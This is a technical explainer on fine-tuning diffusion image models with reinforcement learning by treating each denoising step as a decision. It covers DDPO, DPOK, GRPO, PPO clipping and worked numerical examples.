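# Fine-tuning diffusion models by treating each denoising step as a decision

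## Diffusion models, reward functions and policy gradients

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image systems are diffusion models. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of captioned pictures. Imitation does not guarantee that it will draw the right number of objects or give them the right colours, so developers often train it further to raise a numerical score given to its finished images. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models by treating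 each denoising step as a decision. The idea has since spread to newer kinds of image model, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in one line of this work since the middle of 2025.

### Training and sampling

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise ε, drawing a separate random number for every value in the image. At noise level t the mixture is

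x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where the constant ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at t = 1 to nearly 0 at t = T, so that x_T is practically pure noise. The network receives x_t and t, and in a text-to-image model also the prompt c, and it has to estimate ε. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖², averaged over images, noise draws and timesteps. Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ε_θ for its estimate.

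Making a new image runs in the opposite direction. The sampler draws x_T from a standard Gaussian and then, for t = T, T − 1, and so on down to 1, draws

x_(t−1) ~ N(μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I)

A denoising step moves from x_t to the cleaner x_(t−1) by sampling from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose variance σ_t² is a constant chosen beforehand. To get the mean, the sampler subtracts a scaled share of the predicted noise from x_t and rescales the result. It then adds fresh noise of size σ_t. The whole series x_T, ..., x_0 is called a trajectory. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and left out the fresh noise at the last one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why the number is so large. When each step removes only a little noise, the true distribution of the cleaner state is close to a Gaussian. With a big step, that distribution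 would cover several quite different continuations, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

The network's output also gives a preview of the result. Solving the mixing formula for x_0, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, yields a predicted clean image from any intermediate state:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √(ᾱ_t)

Lai and colleagues point out that even a perfect network can return only the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. At high noise levels that average is blurry, which makes it hard to judge an early step from the preview. Early steps settle the overall layout of the picture, and later ones add the fine detail.

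How probable is a given finished image under the model? The answer is an integral over all the trajectories that could have ended in it:

p_θ(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_(T−1) | x_T, c) · ... · p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c) dx_1 ... dx_T

Every intermediate state has as many dimensions as the image itself, and the network's nonlinear output sits inside each factor, so nobody can evaluate the integral in closed form. Ordinary diffusion training gets round this by working with a bound on the log-likelihood. The probability density of one step, on the other hand, is simple. It is the Gaussian density above, and its logarithm is

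log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = −‖x_(t−1) − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

Given the two states, one evaluation of the denoiser gives this per-step likelihood exactly, and ordinary backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to θ. The methods of 2023 depend almost entirely on the likelihood being tractable for a single step, even though it is intractable for the whole image.

### Latent space, guidance and flows

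Large image models rarely run this process on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, in which an autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller array and the diffusion model works entirely on these arrays. A single pass through the decoder turns the last array into a picture. The states x_t are then compressed arrays, and a reward function that takes a picture as input can be computed only after decoding.

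Classifier-free guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without the conditioning information, by deleting that information at random during training, and at sampling time replaced the noise estimate by (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − w · ε_θ(x_t, t). Raising w improves individual samples and their match to the prompt and makes the set of samples less varied. (Fan and colleagues write the same formula with a weight equal to 1 + w, so that "no guidance" is 1 in their notation and 0 in that of Ho and Salimans.)

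Flow-matching models learn to predict a velocity, whereas earlier models learned to predict noise. In *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network by regression to give the direction and speed of movement at each point between noise and data. The sampler follows this velocity by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Stable Diffusion 3 uses a straight-line version, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). In this version, sampling runs from time 1 to time 0, the noisy state is x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, and the velocity along the line is ε − x_0, which the sampler follows backwards. According to *ConceptAttention* (2025), the widely used image model FLUX is of the same type. An ODE sampler adds no noise after the start, so the same x_T always gives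 the same image, and the steps lack the Gaussian density described in the previous section.

### Scores for finished images

The usual training loss measures how well a network predicts noise, and a good likelihood is a poor guide to image quality. Ho and colleagues compared two training objectives on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The model trained on the likelihood bound needed slightly fewer bits to encode test images than the one trained on the simplified squared error (at most 3.70 per dimension, against 3.75). But its FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), was 13.51, against 3.17. One small dataset isn't conclusive, but it shows that a model with a better likelihood can produce worse images.

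A reward function takes a finished image x_0, usually with its prompt c, and returns a single number r(x_0, c) that scores the image. The training algorithm doesn't need access to the function's internals, so the function can be almost anything, from a line of arithmetic to a large neural network.

The simplest example is file size. Black and colleagues compressed each generated image as a JPEG, at a fixed resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, and rewarded small files in one task and large files in another. Captions hardly ever mention file size, so a user cannot ask for it in a prompt. File size does not measure image quality, but it is exact and takes little compute to calculate, which makes it a convenient test of whether an algorithm can optimise a reward at all.

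To measure image quality, Black and colleagues used the LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. The predictor is a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a common vector space. Its makers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated images in that data are mostly artwork, so the predictor may well favour paintings over photographs regardless of the prompt.

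The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, but ImageReward, which Fan and colleagues used, scores both how well an image fits the prompt and how good it looks. Its developers trained it on a large set of human assessments of text and image pairs. PickScore and HPS (the Human Preference Score, which has several versions) are trained in a similar way. People choose between images made for the same prompt, and the developers fine-tune a vision-language model such as CLIP to give the preferred image a higher score. All these scores are predictions of human judgement and can be wrong, particularly on images unlike those the annotators saw.

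GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the objects named in its prompt, with the specified counts, colours or positions. A picture of three dogs fails a prompt for four, however good it looks. Esser and colleagues used GenEval to test prompt understanding, and later work also uses it as a reward for training.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Suppose that a model with parameters θ produces an output y with probability p_θ(y), and that y then earns a reward r(y). The aim is to raise the expected reward J(θ) = ∫ p_θ(y) r(y) dy. Let ∇ denote the gradient with respect to θ. Since r does not depend on θ,

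∇J = ∫ ∇p_θ(y) · r(y) dy

The chain rule gives ∇ log p_θ = ∇p_θ / p_θ, and therefore ∇p_θ = p_θ · ∇ log p_θ. Putting this into the integral turns it back into an average over the model's own samples:

∇J = ∫ p_θ(y) · ∇ log p_θ(y) · r(y) dy = E[ r(y) · ∇ log p_θ(y) ]

This is the REINFORCE estimator. (Moving the gradient inside the integral requires some smoothness, which Fan and colleagues state as a condition of their version.) In practice, one draws a batch of outputs, scores them, and changes θ so that each output becomes more probable in proportion to its reward. The method requires the gradient of log p_θ(y) for the outputs drawn, but not the derivative of r.

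The estimate is correct on average but very noisy in any one batch. The simplest remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, where b is a number that does not depend on the sampled output. Suppose all the images in a batch score between 5 and 6 on the aesthetic scale. Plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every one of them, and the differences between them emerge only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting b = 5.5 immediately gives the better images a positive weight and the worse ones a negative weight.

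The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged because

E[ b · ∇ log p_θ(y) ] = b · ∫ ∇p_θ(y) dy = b · ∇1 = 0

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so raising some must lower others, and a constant weight on all of them cancels out. The difference r(y) − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better an outcome was than expected. Many algorithms use a value function as their baseline, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward from the current state. Liang, Fang and colleagues note in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) that the high variance of REINFORCE led to this pairing of a policy with a learned value function, known as an actor-critic architecture.

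### Clipping and groups

REINFORCE also needs new samples after every update, because its formula holds only for samples drawn from the current model. This takes a lot of compute when drawing each sample means running a large image model for dozens of steps. Weighting each sample by the importance ratio ρ = p_θ(y) / p_old(y), where p_old is the model that drew the samples and p_θ is the current one, corrects the average, so the same batch can be reused for several updates. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ a lot, because a few samples with very large ratios then dominate the sum.

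Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method of 2017 that became standard well beyond image generation, deals with this by clipping. For a sample with advantage A it maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

where clip replaces any ρ outside the interval by the nearer end of it, and δ is a small number. Take δ = 0.2. For a good sample with A = 1, the objective grows with ρ until the sample has become 20% more probable than it was under the old model; after that the objective stays at 1.2 and its gradient is zero. For a bad sample the gradient vanishes once the probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum matters when the update has gone the wrong way. If a good sample has become less probable, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two and its gradient still pulls the probability back up. Clipping does not strictly limit how far the model moves, because the updates for other samples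 change the same parameters, but it stops each sample from pushing further in a direction that has already gone far enough.

PPO normally relies on a learned value function. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models, does without one. It draws a group of G outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

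which then goes into PPO's clipped objective. If four images score 4, 5, 5 and 6, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 0.71, and the advantages come to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A hard prompt on which every image scores poorly still produces useful comparisons, provided that the scores differ. If they are all equal, the group teaches nothing.

The argument that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient applies only partly to GRPO. The group mean includes the reward of output i, so it is not independent of that output. This multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, which shrinks it without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the gradient more substantially, because it gives prompts with small differences in reward the same weight as prompts with large ones.

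### KL divergence

A model that chases a reward can wander far from what it learned in pretraining, and the usual way of measuring that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q it is the average, over samples x from p, of the difference in log-probability:

KL(p ‖ q) = E[ log p(x) − log q(x) ]

It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and in general KL(p ‖ q) differs from KL(q ‖ p).

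For two Gaussians with means μ_p and μ_q and the same variance σ² in every direction, the normalising constants cancel and the difference in log-probability is (‖x − μ_q‖² − ‖x − μ_p‖²) / (2σ²). Under p, the average of ‖x − μ_p‖² is dσ² in d dimensions, and the average of ‖x − μ_q‖² is dσ² + ‖μ_p − μ_q‖². What remains is

KL(p ‖ q) = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² / (2σ²)

Two copies of a diffusion model that use the same sampler have the same σ_t at every step. The divergence between them for one denoising step from the same noisy state is therefore the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by twice the variance. Computing it takes one extra run of the frozen copy.

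### A score with no gradient and no likelihood

Some scores that could be used to train a diffusion model are computed only from the finished image and cannot be usefully differentiated. JPEG compression rounds its coefficients, and file size is a whole number of bytes. An object detector's output on whether an image contains four dogs also has no useful gradient. Other scores, such as ImageReward, are neural networks and do have gradients, but those gradients must pass back through every denoising step to reach θ. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients because they judged that this backpropagation would use too much memory and be prone to numerical instability.

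REINFORCE does not require the gradient of the reward, but it does require the gradient of log p_θ(y), which no one can compute when y is the finished image. Black and colleagues note that one can instead use the ordinary denoising loss, weighted by reward, but this loss comes from a bound on the likelihood, and the method optimises the expected reward only very approximately. The alternative is to treat each denoising step, rather than the whole image, as an action, whose Gaussian probability is known exactly.

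## How the denoising chain becomes a decision process

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually state their problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule that gives the next state, and a reward for each action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the transition and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the goal of training is to raise the expected return.

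Black and colleagues and Fan and colleagues, working independently, mapped the denoising chain onto these terms in the same way:

- The state is (c, t, x_t), which holds the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy array.
- The action is the next, cleaner array x_(t−1).
- The policy is the Gaussian p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) from which the sampler draws at timestep t.
- The process starts at (c, T, x_T), with a prompt from the training set and x_T from N(0, I).
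- The transition leads with certainty to (c, t − 1, x_(t−1)).
- The reward is r(x_0, c) for the action taken at t = 1, which produces the finished image, and zero for every earlier action.

The timestep belongs in the state because the mean and variance for the same array depend on the noise level. Fan and colleagues leave t out of the state but let the policy depend on the step number, which is equivalent. Black and colleagues define the reward as arriving at t = 0, which is off by one. The process has already stopped by then, so a program that followed this definition literally would never collect any reward. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) makes the same error. Fan and colleagues number the decisions upwards from 0 and correctly put the reward at decision T − 1.

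The expected return of this process equals the expected reward of the finished images, and the proof takes two lines:

return = 0 + ... + 0 + r(x_0, c) = r(x_0, c)

E[return] = E_c ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_(T−1) | x_T, c) · ... · p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0 ... dx_T = E_c ∫ p_θ(x_0 | c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0

The last equality integrates x_1 to x_T out of the product, which by definition leaves the probability of the finished image. The proof is exact, and its only condition on the reward function is that the average must exist.

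### A two-step example

A model small enough to work through by hand makes "images" that are single numbers. It has no prompt and takes two denoising steps:

x_2 ~ N(0, 1)

x_1 ~ N(0.5 · x_2 + θ, 0.25)

x_0 ~ N(x_1 + θ, 0.01)

The second number in each bracket is a variance. The only parameter, θ, shifts the mean of both steps. The reward is −(x_0 − 1)², so the best image is the number 1. Suppose that at θ = 0 the sampler draws the trajectory 0.2, 0.4, 0.45.

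| Decision | State (t, x_t) | Policy in that state | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0.2) | N(0.1, 0.25) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second | (1, 0.4) | N(0.4, 0.01) | 0.45 | −0.3025 |

The starting value 0.2 is part of the first state but is not an action. The value 0.4 is first an action and then part of the next state. After the second decision, the process stops in the state (0, 0.45) with a return of −0.3025.

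Here it is easy to check that the return equals the reward. Adding the steps gives x_0 = 0.5 · x_2 + 2θ plus the noise of both steps, so x_0 has mean 2θ and variance 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.51. The expected reward is therefore −(2θ − 1)² − 0.51. At θ = 0 this is −1.51, so the trajectory in the table did much better than average. The expected reward is highest at θ = 0.5, where it is −0.51 because of randomness that θ cannot remove.

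### The whole image as a single action

A simpler mapping treats generating the whole image as one decision. The prompt c is the state, the finished image x_0 is the action, p_θ(x_0 | c) is the policy, and the process ends with the reward r(x_0, c). The objective is the same. Black and colleagues place reward-weighted regression, which trains on the reward-weighted denoising loss, in this one-step process.

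A policy gradient in this process would require log p_θ(x_0 | c), the log-likelihood of the whole image, which is usually intractable. It can be computed in the two-step example because each mean is a linear function of the previous state. At θ = 0, x_0 follows N(0, 0.51), and its density at 0.45 is about 0.46. The multi-step version requires only the density of each action in the state where the sampler took it. For the trajectory above, these densities are about 0.67 and 3.52 (a density can exceed 1).

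REINFORCE then applies with the entire trajectory as its output y. The logarithm of the trajectory's density is a sum:

log p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T | c) = log p(x_T) + log p_θ(x_(T−1) | x_T, c) + ... + log p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c)

The first term does not contain θ, and every other term is a per-step log-likelihood, which is known exactly.

This exactness comes with added noise. Many trajectories can end in the same image and earn the same reward, but each gives a different gradient. The gradient of log p_θ(x_0 | c) is the average of these gradients over all the trajectories that end in x_0. An estimate from one trajectory is correct on average, but it has more variance than one computed from the image's own likelihood would have.

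### An environment that only copies

In most reinforcement learning problems, the environment determines the result of an action. A robot applies a torque, for example, and physics determines where the arm ends up. In the denoising process, the action is itself the next state, so the probability of a whole trajectory is known exactly without a model of the outside world. A program can also save any intermediate state and continue from it any number of times, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. Barceló and colleagues use this to train the later steps while keeping the broad layout of the image in place. They add noise to a finished image up to a chosen level t and draw several trajectories from there. This changes only the starting distribution, not the states, actions or rewards.

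Once the environment has supplied the prompt and x_T, all the remaining randomness comes from the policy. Reinforcement learning depends on this randomness, because always taking the action that currently seems best never reveals whether another would have been better. In many other applications, training also adjusts the variance of the policy's actions. Fan and colleagues keep the variance fixed and train only the mean, so the sampler's noise schedule determines how much the model explores at each step. In the two-step example, the standard deviation is 0.5 at the first decision and 0.1 at the second, so exploration is five times as wide at the first.

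The number of decisions is also fixed in advance. Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps, and their policy could not stop early on an easy prompt or take more steps on a hard one. Because every trajectory has the same length, discounting (multiplying a reward by a factor below 1 for each step of delay) would shrink all returns by the same proportion and leave the best policy unchanged.

A policy gradient requires states, actions with computable probabilities, and a return, but not an environment that responds to the actions. The denoising chain meets these requirements, though it is arguably a decision process only in a thin sense, because nothing outside the model responds while the image takes shape. The prompt is known from the start, the reward function scores only the finished image, and the only uncertainty at an intermediate step is the noise the model will add later. Each step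 starts from what the previous one actually produced, including the noise, so a trained policy can learn to correct an unlucky draw.

### Deterministic samplers and guidance

The policy includes both the network and the sampler's noise schedule, number of steps and guidance weight. Changing any of these sampler settings changes the distribution of actions, even if θ stays the same. Some popular settings don't fit the definition of a policy well.

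With a deterministic sampler, σ_t = 0 and the policy puts all its probability on one action. The process is still an MDP, and its return still equals the reward, but the action no longer has a density. Even before σ_t reaches zero, the density becomes very sensitive to small changes in θ. In the last step of the example, with x_1 held at 0.4 and the draw half a standard deviation above the mean, as in the table, raising θ by 0.01 increases the density of the action by about 5% at the original standard deviation of 0.1. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the same change lowers the density by a factor of more than 10^19, because the mean moves ten standard deviations. At exactly zero, the old and new policies choose different actions, so an importance ratio between them is meaningless.

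An ODE sampler is deterministic at every step. Its only random draw is x_T, which belongs to the environment, so the policy does not explore. Methods for flow-matching models therefore first turn the ODE sampler into a random one. A sampler that is otherwise random may still have one deterministic step. Ho and colleagues, for example, added no noise at the last step of the chain, so a policy-gradient method has to skip that step or add noise to it.

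With guidance, the sampler computes the mean of the next state from a mixture of the prompted and unprompted noise estimates, and the policy is the Gaussian around that mean. Black and colleagues used a guidance weight of 5, in the notation where 1 means no guidance, so their mixture was 5 · ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − 4 · ε_θ(x_t, t). A likelihood computed from the prompted estimate alone would describe a different distribution from the one the sampler used.

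Black and colleagues kept the guidance weight fixed and used the mixed estimate in both sampling and training. When they trained only the prompted estimate, performance fell quickly after the first round. They suspect that each update makes the guidance weight unsuitable for the changed model, which then produces worse samples for the next round to learn from. They plot this comparison for a version of reward-weighted regression, where training on the mixed estimate made no difference after one round but was essential in later ones. The comparison is therefore indirect evidence about policy gradients, but the mismatch in likelihoods is already a sufficient reason to train on the mixed estimate with those methods.

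### A decision process inside another

In robot control, a finished sample can itself be an action. Diffusion Policy uses a robot's current observations to denoise random numbers into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence and observes the result, and the model then generates the next sequence. Ren, Lidard and colleagues fine-tuned such models in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO, 2024) by placing the denoising process inside the robot's decision process.

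Let s_n be the robot's situation before its n-th sequence of movements, and let u_t be that sequence at noise level t. The state is then (s_n, t, u_t), the action is u_(t−1), and the policy is a Gaussian as before, with s_n in place of the prompt. When t > 1, the environment copies the action into the next state and gives no reward. When t = 1, the action is the finished sequence u_0, which the robot carries out. The world then moves to a new situation s_(n+1), and the reward depends on s_n and u_0. The environment also supplies fresh noise u_T, from which the next sequence starts.

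The unusual features of the image case hold within each denoising chain but not at its end, where the environment responds to the model's output. The combined process can be very long because, as Ren and colleagues note, Diffusion Policy often uses up to 100 denoising steps. A task that takes ten sequences of movements can therefore have 1,000 decisions and at most ten rewards. Earlier researchers had conjectured that policy gradients would work poorly here because the longer effective horizon would make the gradient too noisy. Ren and colleagues found the opposite for models pretrained on demonstrations. In their benchmarks, DPPO had the best overall results of the reinforcement learning methods they compared for diffusion-based policies.

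Some of their choices follow from the nested structure. Their value function depends only on the robot's situation s_n, which made training more efficient and stable than also including the half-denoised movements. They also give less weight to the noisier denoising steps. They found that fine-tuning only the last few steps, with a frozen copy of the model for the earlier ones, saved time and memory without hurting final performance. The frozen steps then become part of the environment, which supplies a partly denoised sequence as the starting point, much as Barceló and colleagues start from a partly noised image.

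As with images, each denoising step is treated as a decision because the likelihood of the finished action is intractable, as *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) notes. Later work still uses the nested process. *REFINE-DP* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots that handle objects while moving. *MoDex* (2026) studies a robot hand that grasps several objects in turn, and calls DPPO the primary reinforcement learning method for fine-tuning diffusion policies.

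### Where the idea came from

Treating image generation as a series of decisions is an idea almost as old as diffusion models. In *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making*, Bachman and Precup (2015) considered generative models that set their variables one after another. They described such a model as a policy in an MDP with a fixed number of steps, whose final states are distributed like the model's outputs. In general, each choice may depend on all earlier ones, so the state must contain the whole history. A diffusion model is simpler because the latest array can replace that history.

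One of the worked cases in Bachman and Precup's paper is the model that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in 2015. Black and colleagues cite that model as a diffusion model, although they describe Bachman and Precup's work as predating diffusion models. Bachman and Precup showed that training the 2015 model is a form of guided policy search, in which a policy learns to match trajectories from a guide that has extra information. The guide starts with a real image, adds noise step by step, and supplies the resulting series in reverse. Ordinary diffusion training thus already teaches a policy, but by imitation and without an outside reward. In their own experiments, which involved filling in missing parts of small pictures, Bachman and Precup minimized the negative log-probability that the model gave to the true pixels.

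Fan and Lee (2023), in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, moved from imitation to reward, and believed they were the first to train diffusion models with reinforcement learning. They wanted good images from far fewer denoising steps. They argued that with so few steps, imitating the reversed noising process is no longer the best strategy, and a model may do better by finding its own route from noise to data. Their MDP is the one defined above without the prompt, and in their words "the action is to choose the next state". Their fine-tuned models produced images in 10 sampling steps that were comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of the 1,000-step model.

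Fan and Lee took their reward from a critic like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The critic learns to give generated images a higher average score than real images, by as wide a margin as it can, and the diffusion model learns to narrow that margin. The reward is the negative of the critic's score. Since the best critic depends on the images that the model currently makes, the reward function changes as θ changes. Fan and Lee proved that, when the critic is optimal for the current θ, one can still treat it as fixed and apply the ordinary policy gradient.

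Later work in 2023 kept this construction but replaced the critic. Fan and colleagues adapted the theorem to a fixed reward and a prompt, and Black and colleagues followed the same derivation for arbitrary reward functions. Replacing the critic also removed a safeguard. When generated images match the data perfectly, the critic can't distinguish them from real ones, so it gives no signal to change the model. A fixed reward, such as an aesthetic score, can keep changing the model past that point, and nothing in the decision process itself keeps the images close to real ones.

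## The policy gradient over denoising steps and the DDPO experiments

Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. It applies REINFORCE to whole trajectories, using the sum of per-step log-likelihoods given above. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ]

Here t runs from 1 to T, and the average is over prompts and over trajectories drawn from the current model. Statisticians call the gradient of a log-density the score function, so this version is called DDPO_SF.

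To compute the estimate, the sampler first draws a trajectory as usual and saves every state, and the reward function scores the finished image. The training program then goes through the saved states one at a time. At each state x_t, it runs the denoiser, computes the log-density of the x_(t−1) that the sampler drew, and backpropagates through that single evaluation. The program treats the saved states as fixed data, so it only has to hold one step's computation in memory at a time. It weights every step's gradient by the same reward, r(x_0, c).

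A REINFORCE estimate requires samples from the current model, so DDPO_SF makes one update per batch and then draws new images.

### Which steps dominate the gradient

For a Gaussian denoising step, differentiating the log-density gives

∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = (x_(t−1) − μ_θ) · ∇μ_θ / σ_t²

The sampler produced x_(t−1) by adding noise σ_t · z to the mean, where z is a standard Gaussian draw. Until θ changes, the difference x_(t−1) − μ_θ is exactly that noise, and the expression becomes z · ∇μ_θ / σ_t. The update moves the mean in the direction of the added noise if the image turned out well, and in the opposite direction if it turned out badly. The gradient is proportional to 1/σ_t, so it is largest at the steps that add the least noise.

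The effect appears in the two-step example, where the trajectory was 0.2, 0.4, 0.45 and the reward was −0.3025. θ shifts both means one for one, so ∇μ_θ = 1.

| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Noise added by the sampler | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Score term, z / σ | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Score term times raw reward | −0.363 | −1.51 |
| Score term times advantage | 0.92 | 3.84 |

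With the raw reward, both contributions are negative, so plain REINFORCE would make this trajectory less probable even though its reward was much higher than average. Subtracting the expected reward as a baseline corrects this. From a starting value of 0.2, x_0 has mean 0.1 and variance 0.26, so the expected reward is −0.9² − 0.26 = −1.07. (The −1.51 in the previous section averages over all starting values.) The advantage is −0.3025 + 1.07, or about 0.77, which makes both contributions positive.

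The second step still contributes four times as much as the first, although the two steps contribute equally to the exact gradient. The expected reward is −(2θ − 1)² − 0.51, whose derivative at θ = 0 is 4. Each step accounts for 2 of this because shifting either mean moves x_0 by the same amount. For trajectories that start at 0.2, the exact contributions are 1.8 and 1.8. The contributions from single trajectories vary around these values with a standard deviation of about 3.0 at the first step and 10.2 at the second. Reducing the standard error of each average to a tenth of its true value would therefore take about 285 trajectories for the first step and about 3,200 for the second.

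In a real model, the gradient for the network's weights also depends on how strongly the network's output moves the mean, and it moves the mean less at the low-noise steps. In the 1,000-step sampler of Ho and colleagues, σ_t is about 13 times smaller at the last noisy step than at the first, but the gradient with respect to the predicted noise is only about five times larger there. The imbalance can be worse in other samplers. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) derived the same kind of formula for Flow-GRPO, a later method for flow-matching models, and measured gradients that differed about 20-fold across steps and grew as the noise fell. Several later methods reweight the steps for this reason.

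### Several updates from one batch

To get several updates from one batch, Black and colleagues also used an importance-sampled version, DDPO_IS:

∇J ≈ E_old[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ρ_t · ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ]

where ρ_t = p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) / p_old(x_(t−1) | x_t, c), and E_old averages over trajectories from the model that drew the batch. They print this as an equality, but it is exact only when θ has not yet moved. An exact correction would weight every term by the product of the ratios of all T steps, and a product of 50 noisy ratios varies enormously from one trajectory to the next. The per-step ratio varies less, at the price of some bias.

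Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, worked out how large that bias can be. The per-step form is the gradient of a first-order approximation to the improvement in expected reward, which omits interactions between changes at different steps. For T decisions, the approximation overstates the improvement by at most 2 · R · T(T − 1) · D², where R is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state (half the average of |ρ_t − 1|). With 50 decisions, the coefficient of R · D² is 4,900. The appendix has a tighter bound, linear in T, but both guarantees require each step's policy to stay close to the old one.

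In the two-step example, per-step weighting in effect adds the gain from shifting the first mean alone to the gain from shifting the second alone, which gives 2 · (1 − (θ − 1)²). The true gain is 1 − (2θ − 1)². At θ = 0.05 the two values are close, at 0.195 and 0.190, but at the true optimum, θ = 0.5, they are 1.5 and 1. The approximation keeps rising until θ = 1, where the true gain is zero because the two shifts together have moved the average image from 0 to 2, past the target of 1. An optimiser that followed the approximation that far would undo all its progress.

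DDPO_IS therefore uses PPO's clipped objective, with a separate ratio for each denoising step.

### The training loop

One iteration of DDPO_IS runs as follows, with the settings that Black and colleagues used in all their main experiments:

1. Draw prompts at random from the training list and generate 256 images, with 50 denoising steps each. Save every state and its log-likelihood.
2. Score the finished images. From each score, subtract a running mean for that prompt and divide by a running standard deviation.
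3. Split the images into four minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, add up the gradient of the clipped objective over all 50 steps of every trajectory and update the network once.
4. Throw the images away and start again.

DDPO_SF differs only in the third step, where it makes a single update from all 256 images. Both versions train only the denoising network, at a learning rate of 0.00001, and keep the text encoder and image autoencoder frozen. They calculate likelihoods from the guided prediction that the sampler drew from.

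Each iteration includes 12,800 denoising decisions but only 256 reward queries. Each image is used in only one of the four updates, so DDPO_IS does not really reuse its samples. The importance ratios are all exactly 1 for the first minibatch. The weights matter only for the other three, because their images come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

DDPO uses the running mean in the second step as its baseline instead of a learned value function. Each prompt needs its own mean. If butterflies score higher than rats on the aesthetic scale whatever the model does, a shared mean would give nearly every butterfly a positive advantage and nearly every rat a negative one. GRPO averages over a group of images for the same prompt, but DDPO draws prompts independently. With 398 prompts and 256 images per iteration, a prompt comes up less than once per iteration on average, so the program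 has to store earlier scores. This baseline doesn't account for the starting noise, so in the two-step example it would settle near −1.51 instead of −1.07, and the contributions would be 1.45 and 6.04.

### A clip range of 0.0001

PPO commonly clips probability ratios to within 0.2 of 1. Black and colleagues found they needed a far smaller clip range, 0.0001. This seems too small for training to work, because a model that could change the probability of a denoising step by only 0.01% would hardly learn anything.

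The log-density of the whole array is the sum over its coordinates, but DDPO's code probably stores the average, which would explain its clip range of 0.0001. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Controlled GRPO* that practical implementations of Flow-GRPO, which has the same clip range, store the average.

Stable Diffusion's compressed array for a 512 by 512 image has 16,384 coordinates. If an update shifts the predicted mean by 1% of σ_t in every coordinate, the logarithm of the true ratio under the old policy follows a Gaussian with mean −0.82 and standard deviation 1.28, so ratios between 0.12 and 1.6 are common. Dividing the logarithm by 16,384 reduces the mean to −0.00005 and the standard deviation to about 0.00008. A clip range of 0.2 would then never take effect, while one of 0.0001 would be about the size of a typical change. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a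 guide to reinforcement learning for language models, the method GSPO likewise averages the log-ratio over all the tokens of an answer and needs a clip range of around 0.0001, compared with the usual 0.2 for single tokens.

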